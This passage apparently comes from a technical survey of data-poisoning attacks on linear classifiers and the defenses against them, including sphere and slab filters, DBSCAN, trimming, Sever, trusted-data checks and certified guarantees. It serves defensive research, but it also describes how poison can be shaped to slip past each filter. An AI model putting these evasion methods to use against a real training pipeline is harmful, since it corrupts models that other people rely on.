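Conditions similar to the flip rule apply to a learner that updates its weights after each example. Wang and colleagues studied logistic regression trained this way on examples that pass fixed filters. Each update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights.

If the sphere around either centroid contains the origin, the filter accepts short vectors in every direction, and the attacker can steer the weights towards any target. The number of poisoned points needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Centring the data midway between the centroids makes the sphere likely to contain the origin, because its radius then only has to exceed half the distance between them.

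A slab filter can be much stronger. If the slabs of the two classes lie entirely on opposite sides of the origin, every accepted yx has a positive component along the line from the negative centroid to the positive one. No number of poisoned points can then move the weights backwards along that line from where they started. When the origin is midway between the centroids, the slabs lie on opposite sides of it if s < D²/2, the same condition that keeps mislabelled points from crossing the midpoint.

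The same argument applies to an SVM without a constant term, because its weight vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of yx. The slab guarantees that this vector never points backwards along the centroid line, but the angle between them can still be almost 90 degrees.

Wang and colleagues also compared two learning tasks in which the attacker adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, and the filter accepts any vector of length up to 1. In the first task, the only inputs are 1 and −1, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second task has 10,000 features, and each clean example is nonzero in only one of them. With probability above 0.99, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

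The flip rule helps explain the difference. In both tasks, poisoned points can reach a distance of 1, so εR is 0.1. The average of yx has length 1 in the first task but only 0.01 in the second, because each clean example in the second task gives information about one feature, while a poisoned point can affect all 10,000.

In experiments on four real data sets, the slab was the most effective filter. On some data it blocked the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The sphere around each centroid worked better than a limit on vector length for breast cancer records, digits and clothing images, but not for IMDB film reviews. The reviews had the highest error under attack, even though Wang and colleagues had reduced each one to 100 features, compared with 784 in the digit images. The number of features alone is therefore a poor guide to which data sets the filters can protect.

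## What to use when the filters are not enough

A defender whose data resemble Enron or IMDB needs more than the sphere and slab filters. The table lists the main alternatives. Koh and colleagues tested the sphere and slab against attacks designed around those filters' rules, but researchers have tested few of the alternatives in this way.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
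| Density-based removal: keep the largest dense cluster in each class | the number of poisoned points | removes poison that lies well outside dense clean data | attacks designed for other filters |
| Trimming: discard the points the model fits worst, then refit | the share of poison, or a way to estimate it | none | an attack that ignores the defense |
| Bounded loss: limit how much one point can add to the training loss | the solution of a non-convex problem | a limit on training error, if the learner minimises mistakes exactly | attacks designed for other defenses |
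| Sever: discard points whose gradients line up | the share of poison | near-optimal loss, given enough well-behaved data | the most harmful of many attacks designed for other filters |
| Reject On Negative Impact: discard points that make a trusted model worse | trusted data and one retraining per point | none | simple attacks, one of which beat it |
| Voting or randomized smoothing | many trained models, or a shortcut | a single prediction stays the same | every attack within the stated limits |

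### Filters based on density

A centroid and two thresholds are a crude description of a class. Ding, Yang and Huang studied a more detailed one in *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (2021), using the clustering method DBSCAN. Within each class, a point is a core point if more than a set number of points lie within a distance r of it. DBSCAN puts core points within r of each other in the same cluster, along with any other points within r of them. The defender keeps the largest cluster in each class and discards everything else.

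Ding and colleagues proved that the largest cluster is very likely to be exactly the clean data if the clean points densely fill a connected region with a smooth boundary and all the poison is more than a distance r from that region. The number of clean points required doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. If the region is ten times as wide as r and has five intrinsic dimensions, the formula requires more than 10 billion points. Ding and colleagues consider the formula overly conservative.

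One comparison, on mushroom records with 112 features, used the F1 score, which is high only if a filter removes most of the poison and little else. Against the min-max attack, with 4% to 10% poison, DBSCAN scored 0.72 to 0.87, the sphere 0.65 to 0.69 and the slab 0.17 to 0.30. The loss and nearest-neighbour filters never exceeded 0.37.

These scores may overstate how well DBSCAN would work in practice. Ding and colleagues adjusted r until the number of points outside the largest cluster equalled the number of poisoned points, which a real defender wouldn't know. The attacks were also designed without regard to density. An attacker who knew the rule could place a chain of small clumps, each less than r from the next, from the clean data to a harmful location, and DBSCAN would join the clumps and the clean data into one cluster.

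Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detection can solve the problem. Even a perfect model of Gaussian data, which gives the exact probability of every possible point, would give no grounds for rejecting the points that shifted the average in the previous section, because each point is ordinary on its own. They also note that methods for making adversarial examples, images altered so that a neural network misclassifies them, already search for inputs with a high loss. That search is the main step of the min-max attack, so an attacker could probably adapt these methods to get past a neural outlier detector.

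### Trimming and why it is hard

Trimming removes the points that a model fits poorly. The defender fits a model to a random subset of the data, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those and repeats. Jagielski and colleagues proposed this method, called Trim, in 2018 for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) improves Trim rather than the sphere and slab filters because both filters had failed on IMDB. That is a weak reason, since the same filters worked well on MNIST-1-7. A better reason is that regression data have no classes, so a slab filter would not have the two class centroids it needs.

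Trim needs an estimate of the share of the data that is poisoned. If the estimate is too low, some poison stays in, and if it is too high, Trim discards useful data. Müller and colleagues' version, iTrim, tries several estimates and stops when the training loss no longer falls sharply. On records used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, adding 2% poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. On 26 data sets, iTrim consistently beat Trim when both started from an overestimate of the poison.

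The attack in these tests was easy to trim. It copies real feature values and moves the number to be predicted to the opposite extreme, which gives the poison the large errors that trimming detects. The SVM attacks of Koh and colleagues instead give the poison a low loss.

Trim can fail on the one-feature data set, which has 100 clean points at ±2. Suppose the attacker adds twenty points at −11 with label +1, and the defender, who knows there are twenty, uses Trim to keep the 100 points that fit best. Discarding the poison would bring the loss to zero. But about 78% of random starting subsets contain at least 16 poisoned points, which is enough to flip the classifier. The poison then has zero loss, so Trim keeps all of it, discards twenty clean points and never recovers. Trying several starting subsets and keeping the result with the lowest loss would solve this example.

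Ding and colleagues considered an SVM that may discard a given number of points to separate the rest by the widest possible margin. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even when the SVM only has to separate a single class from the origin, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Their proof encodes a logic problem, 3-SAT, as a set of points. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of opposite points, and discarding one of them sets the variable's value. Each clause becomes a point that narrows the margin if those values violate it.

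The proof also rules out an approximation method whose running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. It doesn't rule out a fast method for a fixed error, such as one that always comes within 1% of the widest margin, although Ding and colleagues describe it as ruling out a fast approximation for any given error.

### Limiting the loss of each point

The hinge loss has no upper limit, but if the learner minimised the number of mistakes instead, each poisoned point would count as at most one mistake.

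Let θ* be the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the n clean points. Adding εn poisoned points increases its total by at most εn mistakes. The learner chooses a model that makes no more total mistakes than θ* on the combined data, so its clean training error exceeds that of θ* by at most ε. Koh and colleagues write this limit as ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the combined data. With 3 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, both formulas give a limit of 3 percentage points.

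This limit is far below the 21 points of test error that the min-max attack added on Enron, but it applies only to training error. Enron has more features than training e-mails, so some linear classifier can probably fit every e-mail, including the poison. If so, minimizing the number of training mistakes doesn't favor a good classifier over a bad one that also fits every e-mail.

Koh and colleagues also cite proofs that minimising the number of mistakes, even approximately, is computationally hard in the worst case, although the problem may be easier on real data. They suggest trying a bounded loss that approximates the mistake count, but warn that an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

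The same twenty points at −11 illustrate the danger. Suppose the learner uses the hinge loss but caps it at 2 per point:

| Weight θ | Loss on 100 clean points | Loss on 20 poisoned points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.09 | 82 | 40 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The correct classifier, at 0.5, now has by far the lowest total loss. But training that starts at zero and moves downhill ends at −0.09, where every clean point is misclassified. Near zero, the loss on the poisoned points is still below the cap, so they pull harder than the clean data.

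Training with a loss that limits the influence of large errors can work well against simple attacks. Müller and colleagues tested a Huber regressor, whose loss grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large. With 2% poison and no other defense, its error on the warfarin data rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Ding and colleagues tested an SVM with a rescaled hinge loss that levels off for badly misclassified points, but DBSCAN generally preserved more accuracy.

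### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, filter points by their effect on training. For an SVM, the method works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the trained model. (Points with a margin above 1 have zero gradient.)
3. Subtract the average gradient of the point's class, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
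4. Score each point by the square of its component in that direction, and discard the highest-scoring points in each class.
5. Retrain on the remaining points and repeat.

Sever can still give a high score to poison with a low loss. In the example above, ordinary hinge-loss training stops at −0.09, where the clean gradients add up to −200. The poisoned gradients must add up to +200 to cancel them, so each poisoned point contributes +10, compared with −2 for each clean point. Sever would therefore discard the poison, whereas a loss filter would discard clean points. Placing the poison in a tight cluster doesn't help the attacker either, because Sever treats the top direction of variation as suspicious, while the SVD filter treats the top directions as normal.

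A rough calculation shows why Sever works better with many features. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of σ in every direction, and the poisoned gradients add up to γ per clean point. Each poisoned gradient then has an average component of γ/ε in the direction of the shift, which adds at least γ²/ε to the average squared component in that direction. The poison is detectable unless this addition is at most about σ², so γ can reach only about σ√ε. At ε = 3%, that is 0.17σ. A filter that only limits the length of each gradient has to allow lengths of about σ√d, so γ can reach εσ√d. With Enron's 5,116 features, that is 2.1σ.

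Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this form, which holds even if the attacker replaces clean points instead of adding new ones. Their guarantee for SVMs is weaker: with roughly d/ε training points, the expected hinge loss is within about ε^(1/4) of the best possible, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 3%, Enron would need about 170,000 e-mails instead of 4,137, and the permitted excess loss would be 0.42. The experiments also use a simpler version of Sever that discards a fixed share of points in a fixed number of rounds. The evidence for using Sever on data like Enron is therefore experimental.

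In those experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked Enron with the method of Koh and colleagues, using many settings. At ε = 1%, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 3% on clean data. The alternatives, which included filters based on distance from the mean, loss and gradient length, had worst errors between 13.43% and 20.48%. All the filters discarded just enough points to catch every poisoned e-mail in principle, even if the attacker had labelled them all spam. The defender has to know ε to do this.

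At ε = 3%, Sever's error never exceeded 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks, but it was much higher for the other six, reaching 13.53%. In those six, the first trained model classified some of the poisoned e-mails correctly. These e-mails had zero gradient, so Sever missed them, and they raised the error after the other poisoned e-mails were removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six. Diakonikolas and colleagues reran only those six attacks, so the effect of a third round on the other 42 is unknown.

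These are the best results here for any defense tested on poisoned Enron data, and a defender with similar data should probably try Sever first, with at least three rounds. However, an attack designed to evade Sever could do more damage. Judging by the six difficult attacks, one way to build it might be to use several layers of poison, each hidden until the defender removes the one before. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned an attack against Sever on a drug-discovery regression task, and Sever's error stayed fairly small, but they did not tune one on Enron. Koh and colleagues suggest attacking Sever to test it properly.

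### Checking against trusted data

Reject On Negative Impact, the 2008 defense described in the first section, retrains a model on the trusted data once for each new point. Enron's training set with 3% poison has 4,261 e-mails, so checking it would take that many retrainings, although each one is quick if the trusted set is small.

The method has difficulty detecting poisoned points that do harm only in large numbers. Suppose the trusted set contains ten of the clean one-feature points. Their combined pull is 20, so adding a single point at −11 leaves the weight at 0.5 and the defender accepts it. The defender tests each of the twenty poisoned points this way and accepts them all, and together they flip the classifier trained on the full data. A smaller trusted set would be more sensitive. With five trusted points, one point at −11 would flip the model, so the defender would reject it.

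If an attacker gets poison into the trusted set, the check can fail completely. For example, adding two points at −11 to the ten clean ones flips the trusted model. Further poison can't make that model worse, so the defender accepts all of it. Small trusted sets are especially vulnerable, because three bad examples in a set of 100 make up as large a share as 390 in MNIST-1-7's training set.

Careful labelling may not prevent poisoning. Koh and colleagues point to clean-label attacks, in which the attacker submits items that a human expert would label correctly but that still mislead the model. Some defenders have records of earlier attacks and can train a detector on them. This approach works better for natural errors than for poison, because an attacker has no reason to repeat an old attack.

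### Guarantees for a single prediction

The 2017 bound limits average loss. An error limit of 7% allows about 151 mistakes among MNIST-1-7's 2,163 test images, and the attacker may be able to choose which ones. Other certificates guarantee that a particular prediction will not change under any attack of a given size. Gupta and colleagues cite two of the main approaches, partition voting and randomized smoothing.

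Levine and Feizi proposed partition voting in 2020. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each point to a part by its content, so a poisoned point can change only one vote. If 90 of 100 classifiers call an e-mail spam, 39 poisoned points can reduce that majority to 51 against 49 at most. The guarantee covers both added and removed points, and the method works with any kind of classifier.

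Voting works poorly when the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. To withstand εn poisoned points, even a unanimous vote needs more than 2εn classifiers, so each classifier trains on fewer than 1/(2ε) clean points on average. At ε = 3% that is fewer than 17, no matter how large the data set is. A linear classifier trained on 17 e-mails or reviews is unlikely to be accurate.

Randomized smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to label-flipping attacks in 2020, adds noise to the training labels. The defender reverses each label with some probability q, trains a model, and finds the most common prediction over all the random reversals. If q is 0.4, an attacker who changes one label can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose 95% of the noisy models call an e-mail spam. Five changed labels can then raise the share that call it legitimate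 from 5% to at most 38%, so the prediction is still spam. This simple calculation gives no guarantee for six changed labels, or for added points or changed features.

A defender can use such guarantees to bound test error by counting the predictions that are both correct and certified. The bound is usually pessimistic because it allows a different attack on every test point, while an indiscriminate attacker must cause all the errors with a single poisoned training set.

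*Exact certificates for SVMs.* *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies ordinary training, without votes or added noise, for kernel SVMs, which compare training points through a table of similarities. The method replaces training with the conditions that an optimal SVM satisfies. Each condition is either active or not, and these yes-or-no choices turn the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs, but the time can grow exponentially with their size. With two yes-or-no variables per training point, Enron would need 8,274. When the attacker can alter features, the similarities change too, so the method uses bounds on them, which may loosen the certificate.

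If the attacker can only flip labels, the similarities stay fixed, so *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) can give exact answers for SVMs and for sufficiently wide neural networks that behave like them. Its collective version considers many test points under one attack, which avoids the pessimism of certifying them separately. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends exact certification to partition voting. The 2024 method for gradient-based training described earlier covers more kinds of model, but its limits can be loose because it encloses the reachable models in a larger set.

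Exact answers are slow to compute. Gupta and colleagues asked how many training labels an attacker who doesn't know how the defender trains must flip before some linear classifier fits all the labels and misclassifies one test point. They proved that this problem is NP-complete using vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. Their proof turns the network into training data so that each chosen point corresponds to a flipped label.

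The printed proof works only for classifiers without a constant term. If there is a constant term, a large negative value for it can satisfy all the conditions without any flips. Adding enough training points at the origin with label +1 fixes the proof, because they force the constant to be non-negative.

For larger data sets, Gupta and colleagues split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results to get a lower bound on the number of label flips. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the wrong label, train a classifier and count how many original labels differ from its predictions. Their 15 data sets had between 1,335 and 80,136 training points, and each bound took less than four minutes per test point on average. On the largest, a set of census records, the upper bound averaged 2,542 flips, while the lower bound averaged 87 and had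 a median of zero. The lower bound also assumes a learner that fits every training label, which a regularised SVM may not do.

*Limits for any learner.* *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the test point and then changes a fraction η of the training data. It cites an earlier proof that such an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% on some data. For example, suppose a learner predicts the next toss of a fair coin from the majority of 10,000 earlier tosses. An attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 of the earlier ones can make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time.

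A learner that picks its model at random, favouring models with few training mistakes, does better. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that its error exceeds the best possible by at most about √(dη), where η is the fraction of the training data changed and d, for a linear classifier without a constant term, is the number of features. They also prove that no learner can do much better than this on every kind of data. With 3% of the training data changed, √(dη) is above 1 for all four data sets, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even for MNIST-1-7, which has the fewest features, √(dη) is below 1 only if the attacker changes fewer than 17 of the 13,007 images.
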